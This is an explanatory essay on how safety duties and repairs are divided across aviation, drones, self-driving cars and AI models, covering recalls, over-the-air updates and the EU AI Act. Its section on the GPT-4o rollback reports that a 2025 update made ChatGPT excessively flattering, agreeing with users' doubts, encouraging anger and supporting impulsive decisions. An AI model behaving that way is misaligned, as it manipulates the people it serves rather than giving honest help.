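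The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives a 2024 rate of 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation and 0.0 for major scheduled airlines, which had no deaths on board that year. The pilots' association AOPA put the 2024 general aviation rate at 0.57, down from 0.65 in 2023, according to AIN's *AOPA Air Safety Institute Reports Lower GA Accident Rates for 2024* (2026). The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) estimates 0.68 for the 2024 fiscal year.

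The FAA counted 195 fatal accidents and AOPA counted 164, but both rates imply about 28.7 million flight hours. Apart from using slightly different dates, the two organisations therefore differ mainly over which accidents to count. The newest estimate is 0.52 for the 2026 fiscal year up to August 24, from *FlySafe Flyer Summer 2026* (2026), the newsletter of GAJSC, a joint government and industry safety committee.

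The airlines' fatal accident rate rose above zero in 2025. In January, PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided with an Army helicopter near Washington, killing all 64 people on the airliner, and in November a UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville. US airlines fly roughly 20 million hours a year, so two fatal accidents come to about 0.01 per 100,000 hours. Even at that rate, an hour of general aviation is more than fifty times as likely to involve a fatal accident as an hour of airline flying.

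### Why fleet operation doesn't explain the whole gap

Airlines fly different aircraft from individual owners, with more experienced pilots, on easier routes, so the fiftyfold difference in safety can't be attributed to professional fleet operation alone.

An airliner has at least two engines, protection against ice and systems that warn of high ground and other aircraft. Many private planes have one piston engine and little of that equipment. Airliners mostly fly between long runways with control towers, while private pilots also use grass strips. General aviation also includes work that airlines don't do, such as crop spraying. Walsh's *Loss of Control Leads GA Fatalities, NTSB Data Shows* (2026) reports that in the ten years to 2025, loss of control in flight accounted for 46% of deaths in personal flying, while low-altitude flying was the leading cause of death in crop spraying.

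Measuring by the hour also makes private flying look worse. A four-hour airline flight includes one take-off and one landing, while a student pilot might practise eight of each in an hour.

AOPA's figures give a rough idea of what better piloting could achieve. Non-commercial aeroplanes had 139 fatal accidents in 2024, a rate of 0.64 per 100,000 hours, and 98 of those accidents had pilot-related causes. If a fleet operator had prevented all 98, the remaining 41 would still give a rate of 0.19, about 19 times the airlines' rate in 2025. Better maintenance would have prevented some of the 41, but probably not enough to bring the rate down to that of the airlines.

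Adjusting for aircraft, training and routes would remove some of the effect of fleet operation itself. An airline chooses its aircraft and the airports it serves, and it can spread the cost of a simulator over thousands of flights, so some of the differences in equipment and training exist because a fleet operator pays for them.

Comparing one fleet with another avoids part of this problem. IATA (2026), the international airline association, reported that airlines on its safety audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. All of them run fleets, so running a fleet doesn't guarantee a good record. The audit may not explain the whole difference, since airlines that pass it may also have newer aircraft and use better airports.

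Some kinds of general aviation are about as safe as the airlines, although their rules are looser, according to Flying's *As Safe As The Airlines?*. The article credits the airlines' record mainly to voluntary cooperation on managing risk. The usual example of safe general aviation is a corporate flight department, which flies under Part 91 but has professional crews and managers. Its record suggests that a competent organisation can matter more than strict rules, although a corporate jet is also a much better aircraft than a 50-year-old single-engine plane.

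### Drones without a licensed pilot

The FAA has proposed rules for long-range drones that would drop the pilot's licence and rely on the operating company instead. Under the current rules for small commercial drones, a person with a remote pilot certificate normally flies one drone at a time and keeps it in sight. Delivery companies want one employee to oversee dozens of drones flying far out of view, which requires special permission.

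Under the proposal, called Part 108, the company would hold the approval and answer for the flights.

- **Maker:** It would declare that the drone meets standards the FAA accepts, and would not need a type certificate.
- **Operating company:** It would need a permit for lower-risk work, such as delivering packages with up to 100 active drones, or a certificate for larger or riskier operations. Certificate holders would need a safety management system.
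- **Staff:** The company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility and flight coordinators to watch over the drones. Neither would need an FAA pilot's licence.

The proposal makes sense when software flies the drones. A test of joystick skill is a poor measure of whether someone can watch 30 drones on a screen and notice the one in trouble. But a licence gives staff some protection against their employer. A dispatcher who refuses to release an unsafe flight can point out that the FAA could take away their licence. A flight coordinator without a licence couldn't make that argument if told to keep the drones flying in gusty wind, and might be fired for refusing.

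Part 108 would also give private pilots a new duty to give way to drones if their aircraft don't broadcast their position electronically, except in certain areas, such as those around airports, as Ryan explains in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Pilots would find it very hard to give way to a small drone they can't see. They could avoid the duty by fitting the broadcasting equipment, so in practice the rule would move some of the cost of preventing collisions from drone companies to people already using the airspace. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal.

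As of December 3, 2026, the White House office that reviews federal regulations was still reviewing the final rule, which it had received on July 10. The legal deadline for issuing the rule is December 7, but the FAA published the original proposal almost a year late, so another delay would not be surprising. The final rule may also differ from the proposal.

### Britain's three roles for self-driving vehicles

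Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* similarly creates separate roles for the organisation responsible for the driving system, the company overseeing driverless journeys and the person in the driving seat.

| Role | Who it is likely to be | Main duty | Possible sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Carmaker or software developer | Keep the vehicle able to drive itself safely and legally | Fines, orders to fix the problem or compensate road users, loss of authorisation |
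| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Robotaxi company | Detect and respond to problems during the journey | Fines, orders to fix or compensate, loss of licence |
| User-in-charge | Person in the driving seat who isn't driving | Take over when asked, and stay fit to drive | Prosecution as a driver, but not for how the car drives itself |

#### The authorised self-driving entity

Before the new rules can apply to a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally with nobody watching the road. A vehicle might pass for motorways in daylight but fail for city streets. The safety principles behind the test must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk.

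The entity must keep the vehicle up to that standard for as long as the authorisation lasts. It must also have a good reputation and enough money, which partly addresses the problem of companies being unable to pay damages.

If the car does something a human driver could be prosecuted or fined for, such as running a red light, the Act treats this as a traffic infraction and the government can act against the entity. The government can legally suspend the authorisation over a single infraction, even if the entity objects. Because one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, a suspension could stop thousands of cars from driving themselves. A regulator would presumably hesitate to do that over one red light, and can instead fine the entity or order it to prevent similar infractions.

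#### The licensed operator

A licensed operator must oversee any journey on which nobody in the vehicle is in a position to drive. The operator must meet similar tests of reputation, finances and competence. A company such as Waymo could be both developer and operator, or a developer could supply the driving system to a separate taxi company.

A Cybercab has no controls to take over, so its owner couldn't be a user-in-charge, and a licensed operator would have to oversee even private trips. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight will be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. Passengers have a defence if they couldn't reasonably have known that the oversight was missing.

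#### The user-in-charge

Suppose a woman is answering emails in the driving seat while an authorised system drives the car on a motorway, and the car speeds through roadworks. She can't be prosecuted for speeding because she wasn't controlling the car. The government would act against the self-driving entity instead.

The user's immunity covers only how the car drives. She can still be prosecuted for being drunk, because she has to be fit to take over. She is also responsible for unpaid tolls, leaving the car parked illegally, and setting off in a car whose condition makes it obviously dangerous.

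If the system asks the user to take over, it must give her enough time and keep driving safely while she gets ready. Once that time runs out, she loses her immunity from criminal charges and becomes responsible for the driving. Even then, the car must cope safely if she doesn't respond, and if it fails to, she isn't guilty of any resulting offence. This seems fairer than Mercedes' terms for Drive Pilot, which left more room to blame the driver. The immunity doesn't settle who pays an injured person.

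#### Hiding safety information

The harshest penalties for companies and their managers concern safety information. A company that gives the government false information relevant to safety, or fails to provide what the law requires, commits an offence unless it took all reasonable precautions. Individuals convicted face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone.

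The government can require each company to name a person responsible for this information. That person is also guilty if the company commits the offence, unless they did everything reasonable to prevent it. Senior managers are guilty if they agreed to it or knowingly let it happen. These rules give somebody inside the company a personal reason to insist on accurate reporting, much as a licence gives a captain a reason to refuse an unsafe flight.

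#### When the rules start

Most of this has yet to take effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, gives these dates:

- **May 15, 2026:** Companies can seek permits for taxi-like and bus-like services using automated vehicles.
- **May 22, 2026:** Applications opened for a pilot scheme, with the first passenger services expected later in the year.
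- **September 9, 2026:** The consultation on the draft safety principles closed.
- **January 7, 2027:** Companies may no longer market a vehicle to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself.

The three main roles depend on further regulations, and the government has been aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. It can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves the safety principles. There can't be a user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle, so nobody in Britain has the new immunity yet.

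California also requires separate permits to put driverless cars on the road and to run a taxi service with them. The motor vehicle department issues the first to the developer, and the utilities commission issues the second to the company carrying passengers. Since July 2026, police there have been able to report a driverless car's traffic violation to the company, because there is no driver to ticket.

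### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system (or has one developed) and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. The Act uses "deployer" more broadly than the industry usually does. An employer that buys a finished hiring tool is a deployer. A travel agency that builds a chatbot around a developer's model and puts its own name on it is probably the chatbot's provider.

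The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, lending and education. Suppose a German retailer buys software to rank job applicants. The software company, as the provider, must manage risks, check its training data, document the system, design it so that people can oversee it, write instructions, and monitor how it performs after the sale. The retailer, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses the system. If the retailer finds a serious risk, it must stop using the software and inform the provider. Either company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

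For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system and no regulator approves it beforehand. This is a weaker check than aviation's certificates. The retailer doesn't need a licence to use the system.

The Act also has no separate role for whoever runs the copies. With a cloud-hosted model, the developer runs them, and its duties as a provider cover some of that work, such as monitoring and security. But nobody has a job like that of the dispatcher, who has the authority to stop the service and can lose a personal licence. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under their own safety laws, so the Act would add little to the rules for a robotaxi.

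#### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer, or any other company, takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

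The third is the easiest to trigger by accident. If a manager at the retailer pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the retailer may have turned an office tool into a hiring system. It could then be responsible for documentation, testing and risk management that would take a specialist software company months to prepare, even though it can't inspect the model.

The original developer must normally give the new provider information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have a reason to forbid this in their terms and leave any customer who ignores the ban to deal with the consequences. They must still give some basic documentation to companies that build on their general-purpose models.

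A separate test in European Commission guidelines from 2025 covers changes to the underlying model. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 30 septillion operations to train (3 × 10²⁵), the modification would need more than 10 septillion, and few companies will come close to that. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the risk has changed, because a small amount of extra training can make a model much more willing to give dangerous answers.

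#### Dates of application

EU legislators agreed in 2026 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, which leaves the duties starting at different times.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, lending and education | December 2, 2027, delayed from August 2, 2026 |
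| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2028, delayed from August 2, 2027 |

The German retailer therefore has another year to meet the high-risk duties, but laws on discrimination and personal data already apply to its hiring.

### When each side relies on the other

Once the law has divided the duties, each company may start to assume that the other has done its part.

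Suppose a robotaxi's software detects 99% of dirty sensors and the depot crew independently catches 95%. Together they miss only 1 dirty sensor in 2,000. If the crew comes to trust the software and stops checking, they miss 1 in 100, which is 20 times as many. If the developer then accepts a cheaper detector that catches 95%, because it believes the crew is still checking, they miss 1 in 20. Each company could give a regulator a sensible reason for what it did, and neither would see the whole problem in its own records.

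Aviation has had this problem despite its long experience. The safety case for the Boeing 737 MAX depended on pilots reacting within seconds when a control system misfired, but their manuals didn't describe that system. Regulators can leave gaps too. Investigators of the 2025 collision near Washington put much of the blame on the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and failing to act on warnings about the risk.

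Under the British Act, the self-driving entity is responsible for most traffic infractions unless the operator's breach of a licensing requirement was the only cause. If an understaffed control room and a software error both contributed, the government can act against both companies. This rule is sensible because neither company can avoid responsibility by showing that the other was also at fault.

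Dividing duties by licence works less well when the operator makes a bad decision without breaking a requirement. Suppose a taxi company sends out 400 cars in snow that their authorisation allows but that a cautious manager would have avoided, and one slides through a red light. If the licence has no rule about snow, the government can penalise the developer but has no grounds to penalise the taxi company that sent the cars out. More detailed licence conditions would help, but nobody can list every kind of bad weather. A general duty to operate safely, like an airline's duty to judge whether each flight is safe, would cover more of these decisions.

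Under the EU AI Act, the provider writes the instructions for use and the deployer has to follow them, so a provider can make its product look safe by requiring more human oversight than any customer will supply. If the instructions for hiring software require someone to spend two minutes reviewing each ranking, a retailer with 5,000 applicants needs about 167 hours of staff time, or four weeks' work for one person. The retailer probably bought the software to avoid that work. The Act requires the provider to design for effective oversight, which should rule out the most unrealistic instructions, but a regulator may not notice the problem until an applicant complains.

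The best protection is probably to make one company responsible for checking that the two sets of duties fit together. An airline has this job for maintenance because it stays responsible for its contractors' work, which gives it a reason to inspect that work. A robotaxi operator could do the same for weather limits and staffing, but only if the developer tells it how often the software needs human help and what it handles badly. The British government can require the companies to share such information. Without it, an operator might hire enough staff in January and find in March that a software update has doubled the number of calls for help.

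## Who controls updates and recalls

An update changes the system a regulator approved, and this can disrupt how the regulator had divided duties. An update can also be the fastest way to repair a fault, so whoever controls updates largely determines how long a known defect stays in use.

For any repair, someone has to notice the problem, decide that it is a defect, and design and install a remedy. Different parties do this work in the four systems below.

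| | Private car | Airliner | Robotaxi | Cloud-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually notices | Owners, dealers, maker | Crews, mechanics, maker | Operator's staff, police, other road users | Users, developer |
| Who decides it needs repair | Maker or regulator | Maker recommends, regulator can order | Developer or regulator | Developer |
| Who installs the repair | Dealer, once the owner brings the car in | Airline's mechanics | Developer, usually over the air | Developer, on its own servers |
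| Who can leave it undone | Owner | Nobody, once an ordered repair is due | Developer, unless a regulator steps in | Developer, and for a while some deployers |

### Why a third of recalled cars stay unrepaired

In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees car recalls. A maker that recalls a car must write to every registered owner within 60 days, even if the repair isn't ready, and must repair the car for free. The owner then has to take the car to a dealer.

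Many owners never have their recalled vehicles repaired. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (April 2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. It measures each recall once the maker has filed at least five quarterly reports, or after about 450 days. The rate is around 87% for vehicles up to three years old and falls as they age. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives a rate of 62.1% for the major carmakers' recalls from 2018 to 2022.

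The completion rate leaves out vehicles that makers list as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. If a recall covers 100,000 cars, the maker lists 10,000 of them as unavailable, and dealers have repaired 60,000, the rate is 60,000 divided by 90,000, or 67%. NHTSA can't verify the makers' lists, and some of the cars on them are probably still on the road.

Recall letters can easily miss owners because the addresses may be years out of date. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year. NHTSA cites one manufacturer's finding that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices. A door-to-door pilot project found nearly half of the registration details wrong. Owners of older cars have also mostly stopped visiting the franchised dealers that carry out recall repairs.

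NHTSA can order a maker to send more recall letters, but it can't make an owner get the car repaired. In the Takata airbag recalls, the largest in American history, repairs doubled in some cases after dealers got better incentives and offered conveniences such as free towing or repairs at the owner's home.

### What slow repair costs

Suppose a defect affects 10,000 vehicles and causes one crash per million vehicle-days of unrepaired use. If the repaired share rises steadily from zero to c over T days, the unrepaired share averages 1 − c/2. Total exposure is then 10,000 × T × (1 − c/2) vehicle-days.

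For a software update that reaches every vehicle over one week, this gives 10,000 × 7 × 0.5, or 35,000 vehicle-days. For a recall that reaches 65.8% of vehicles over 450 days, it gives 10,000 × 450 × 0.671, or about 3 million vehicle-days. The table adds some variations, all measured over the first 450 days.

| Repair | Unrepaired vehicle-days | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Update reaches every vehicle in one week | 35,000 | 0.04 |
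| Same update, sent 30 days late | 335,000 | 0.3 |
| Recall reaches 65.8% over 450 days | 3.02 million | 3.0 |
| Recall reaches 87% over 450 days | 2.54 million | 2.5 |
| Recall reaches 87% in 90 days, then stalls | 0.98 million | 1.0 |
| Update reaches every vehicle in one week but removes only half the risk | Equivalent to 2.27 million | 2.3 |

The average recall leaves 86 times as much exposure as the one-week update, and 3,420 cars still have the defect when it ends. Raising completion to 87% prevents only half a crash unless repairs also happen sooner.

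A fleet can still lose its advantage. Waiting 30 days to send the update adds nearly nine times as much exposure as the rollout itself, and an update that only half works is not much better than an ordinary recall. A robotaxi also drives further in a day than a private car. If it drove five times as far and the risk rose in proportion, the one-week update would leave about 0.2 expected crashes, still far below 3.

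### Rental companies left recalled cars unrepaired

In November 2010, NHTSA began an audit of 15 recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler to find out how well rental companies handled recalls. It concluded that the companies' repairs were incomplete and inconsistent, even though they own their cars and get them back every few days.

GM and Chrysler reported that 10% to 30% of the recalled cars they had sold to rental companies had been repaired after 30 days, about 30% after 90 days, and at least half within a year, according to Auto Rental News' *NHTSA Reviewing Rental Agencies’ Records on Recalled Vehicle Repair* (2011). Ford kept its figures private, saying disclosing them could hurt its sales to rental fleets. Rental companies still generally did better than consumers at getting recalled cars repaired.

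Auto Rental News blamed the delays on rental cars moving around so much that a company could take weeks or months to learn of a recall. Money probably mattered too. If a company rents out cars for $50 a day and repairs take 10,000 of them off the road for two days each, it loses $1 million in rent. At the crash rate in the example above, leaving those cars unrepaired for 100 days would cause one crash on average. A company that expected to pay less than $1 million for that crash would save money by waiting.

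Rental customers couldn't protect themselves, because rental companies had no legal duty to repair recalled cars before renting them out. In 2004, sisters Raechel and Jacqueline Houck died in a Chrysler PT Cruiser they had rented from Enterprise without knowing it was under recall for a fire risk. The car caught fire and hit a truck. The sisters' parents won $15 million in 2010.

A federal law passed in December 2015 bans rental companies with fleets of 35 or more vehicles from renting out cars under an open recall. A company generally has 24 hours from receiving the recall notice to stop renting the cars, or 48 hours if the recall covers more than 5,000 of its vehicles. A used-car dealer may still sell a private buyer a car with an open recall.

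The rental law may not cover robotaxis. It applies to cars "rented without a driver", a phrase Congress wrote for customers who drive themselves.

### Airworthiness directives

Aviation regulators can ban an aircraft from flying until somebody repairs it. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive. The directive names the affected aircraft, the inspection or repair they need, and a deadline in days, flight hours or number of flights. Flying past the deadline without complying is illegal, and each flight is a separate violation. An owner who thinks another repair would be just as safe can ask the FAA to approve it.

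Airworthiness directives apply both to an airline with 400 jets and to a private owner with one propeller plane, whose mechanic has to check for them at the yearly inspection. Even if the plane is 40 years old, its owner can't legally ignore a directive the way a car owner can ignore a recall. Scattered ownership is therefore less of an obstacle to repair than the car figures suggest, provided the law stops people from using unrepaired machines.

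Airlines can also make repairs quickly when they have to. In October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down in flight, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running recent software. On November 28, regulators ordered airlines to fix the problem before each aircraft's next passenger flight, which for most meant reinstalling the previous version of the software. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. By December 1, fewer than 100 still needed the work, even though mechanics had to visit each one.

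### Repairs over the air

An over-the-air update saves a private owner the trip to the dealer. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because their test version of Full Self-Driving could brake without reason. Within days, it told NHTSA that all but 17 had the corrected software. These owners were unusually likely to install it because they had volunteered to test new software, but a completion rate above 99% is still far higher than recalls by letter achieve.

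Owners may also keep some control over whether the remedy works. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to make its Autopilot driver-assistance system better at keeping drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

A robotaxi company doesn't need anyone else's consent to update its cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the company would not send owner notices because it owned all 3,871 affected vehicles. Waymo began updating them on June 16 and had reached every car capable of driving without a human by June 29.

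Some repairs finish before the recall formally begins. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because they could start moving again while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that all the affected vehicles already had new software. A recall like this gives the regulator and the public a record of the fault, but the company has already chosen and installed the remedy.

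### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's June recall followed two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned about closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

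Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on June 8, and the company reported it on June 12 (NHTSA, 2026), within the five working days that makers have after determining that a defect exists. But those five days didn't start until Waymo decided that the problem was a defect, 58 days after the first incident in Phoenix. In the meantime, the freeway restrictions were more important for safety than the recall paperwork.

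The June update was meant to help Waymo's cars recognise construction zones better, give those zones higher priority and slow down inside them. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

By autumn, Waymo's cars were driving into closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

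On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The agency called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents happened after corrective measures had followed the May 18 incidents, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order didn't apply outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

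Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, one for closed freeway lanes and another, which followed a collision, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for hand signals on November 6 but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

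| Recall | Vehicles | Interim restriction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | No driverless freeway trips | Installed June 16–29 |
| November 2026, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No driverless freeway trips | None as of November 30 |
| November 2026, police hand signals | 4,488 | None reported | Completed November 6, before the filing |

Reports of these recalls give conflicting vehicle counts. Both versions of Waymo's June filing list 3,871 cars, counting only those with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Some accounts repeat that number for November, but Rivers gives 4,488 from the later documents, which include the sixth generation. A separate recall in May over flooded roads covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) recorded tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure for that recall.

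#### What the recurrence shows

NHTSA's formula would give the June recall a completion rate of 100%, yet Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again about three months later. A completion rate measures how many vehicles received the remedy, not whether the remedy works. The autumn incidents may have had a different technical cause, since road closures vary and the new recall includes a newer driving system. But a different cause would not make the incidents less dangerous for road workers.

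The school-bus update raises the same doubt. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA began examining in November whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed it.

Because Waymo controlled its fleet centrally, it could still keep every car off freeways while engineers looked for a remedy. A carmaker could only have written to 4,488 owners and asked them to take another road. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

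But that option helps only if somebody uses it in time. Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after the May incidents, yet its cars were still on freeways on November 9, after at least eight incidents in less than six weeks. In California, they stopped only when the DMV changed Waymo's permit. Being able to stop a whole fleet by changing one permit is a safety benefit. The DMV won't let the cars back until Waymo shows that its corrections work, which seems a better test than counting how many cars have the new software.

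### How hosted models change

A cloud-hosted model has no owners to notify. When the developer changes the copies on its servers, users get the new version with their next message and may never find out.

Even small changes in a model's output can break products that rely on it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but a business's product that fed the answers straight into another program would stop working.

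Deployers can reduce this risk by pinning a version, which means requesting a particular dated release instead of the newest one. The travel agency's chatbot answered malaria questions correctly until an update in March, which wouldn't have affected it if the agency had pinned the January version. But pinning also delays corrections. If the January version had been wrong and the March version right, the agency would have kept giving travellers bad advice until it switched.

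A pinned version can also behave differently if the developer changes the software around it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the company hadn't meant to change the models.

A deployer can pin a version only until the developer retires it. OpenAI gave businesses three months' notice before withdrawing the preview of GPT-4.5 from its API in July 2025, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. Checking a replacement with 500 test questions, at five minutes each, would take the travel agency about 42 hours. Many small deployers will presumably skip this testing and learn about problems only when customers run into them.

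People who use a chatbot directly usually can't keep using a particular version of the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. After many users complained, it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A developer that keeps the old version can also reverse a bad update. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot agreed with users' doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions.

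OpenAI later said that several changes, each of which had looked helpful, had probably combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

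By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear from users' reactions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Reversing a defect within four days of release would be fast for a carmaker. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the fault may well have reached more people in those four days than any car recall has.

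OpenAI made every decision in this episode. It released the update despite its testers' doubts, decided when the behaviour had become a defect, and chose the remedy. It then promised to treat problems like flattery as reasons to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates. These promises are sensible, but OpenAI can drop them. The United States has no recall system for chatbots like the one for cars. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

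### Why nobody can recall published weights

A recall order would achieve much less against an open-weight model, because the developer can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version, but someone who wants the model for its dangerous abilities has good reason not to install it.

Withdrawing an AI model does little once other people have copied it. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where possible. The start-up Runway, which had published the model, removed it from the main download site in August 2024 without giving a reason. It remained available because other people had already made copies.

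Carmakers have lists of registered owners, though these may be outdated, but nobody has a list of who holds copies of an open-weight model. A download count doesn't show how many copies people have altered, passed on or deleted, so nobody could calculate a recall's completion rate. A partial recall may still be possible, because many people use open-weight models through cloud companies that could replace a faulty version for all their customers. It would miss private copies, including those held by the people most likely to cause deliberate harm.

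Testing before release is much more important for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer that hosts its own model can correct some mistakes later, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### When users can't refuse an update

The developer's inability to change or recall copies that other people run also protects those people. A hospital that has spent months testing an open-weight model can keep using the version it tested. With a hosted model, it has to accept the developer's retirement date, and any evidence it gathered about the old version may not apply to the new one.

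Users who can't refuse updates also lose bargaining power. A developer could remove a feature they rely on or make the product more restrictive, and they could object only by giving up the product. That is harder for someone who has paid for a Cybercab than for someone with a free chatbot account. An owner may be right to refuse an update, since it could be faulty, and a faulty update reaches everyone who can't refuse it.

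But a right to refuse every update would put other people at risk. A car with a braking defect could injure people other than its owner, and a business that keeps an old chatbot because it is cheaper may expose its customers to a fault the developer has already fixed.

Developers make this conflict worse by combining safety fixes with other changes. Suppose one update corrects a chatbot's medical errors, changes its tone and removes a feature. A deployer that dislikes the new tone has to choose between keeping the errors and accepting all three changes.

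Aviation does better at separating urgent safety repairs from other changes. A manufacturer can recommend improvements in a service bulletin, which a private owner can usually decline. When the regulator finds a danger, it issues an airworthiness directive that makes the repair compulsory. Developers of hosted models could similarly offer urgent safety repairs separately and let deployers postpone everything else for a few months. This would be harder than it is for aircraft, because retraining a model to fix its medical answers can also change how it writes code. Where a repair can't be separated, the developer should at least say what else has changed and keep the old version available for comparison.

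## When one fault reaches the whole fleet at once

A developer that can repair every car within a week can spread a mistake to every car just as quickly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many units fail together. The fault may be in an update or in something the units share, such as a control room, a data centre or a city's electricity supply.

### The same average with a much worst day

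Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each has a probability p of breaking down on any given day. The expected number of breakdowns is Np, whether or not the cars tend to break down together. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number swings around that average, depends heavily on whether they do:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two cars' breakdowns. It is 0 if breakdowns are independent and 1 if either every car breaks down or none does. Because the variance includes this correlation for every pair of cars, even a small ρ has a large effect in a big fleet. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical deviation from the average. The table gives the standard deviation for 4,000 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given day.

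| Correlation ρ | Expected breakdowns per day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 126 |

If the cars in a fleet of 4,000 break down independently, between one and eight stop on most days. With a correlation of 1, no cars stop on 999 days out of 1,000 on average, and all 4,000 stop on the remaining day.

If every breakdown did the same damage, the long-run total would be the same whether cars failed separately or all at once. But the damage grows when breakdowns exceed what a city or company can handle. If tow crews can clear 20 cars a day, independent breakdowns will almost never overwhelm them. If one fault stopped 4,000 cars, clearing them would take 200 days, and the cars still waiting would block roads that ambulances and fire engines need.

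Insurers have a similar problem. If each breakdown costs $10,000, an insurer that charges only for expected losses collects $40,000 a day. Independent breakdowns cost it about that much on most days. But if all the cars failed together on day 100, it would owe $40 million after collecting $4 million. It would need large reserves or insurance of its own, and customers would pay for that through higher premiums, even though the average loss was the same.

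### The CrowdStrike update

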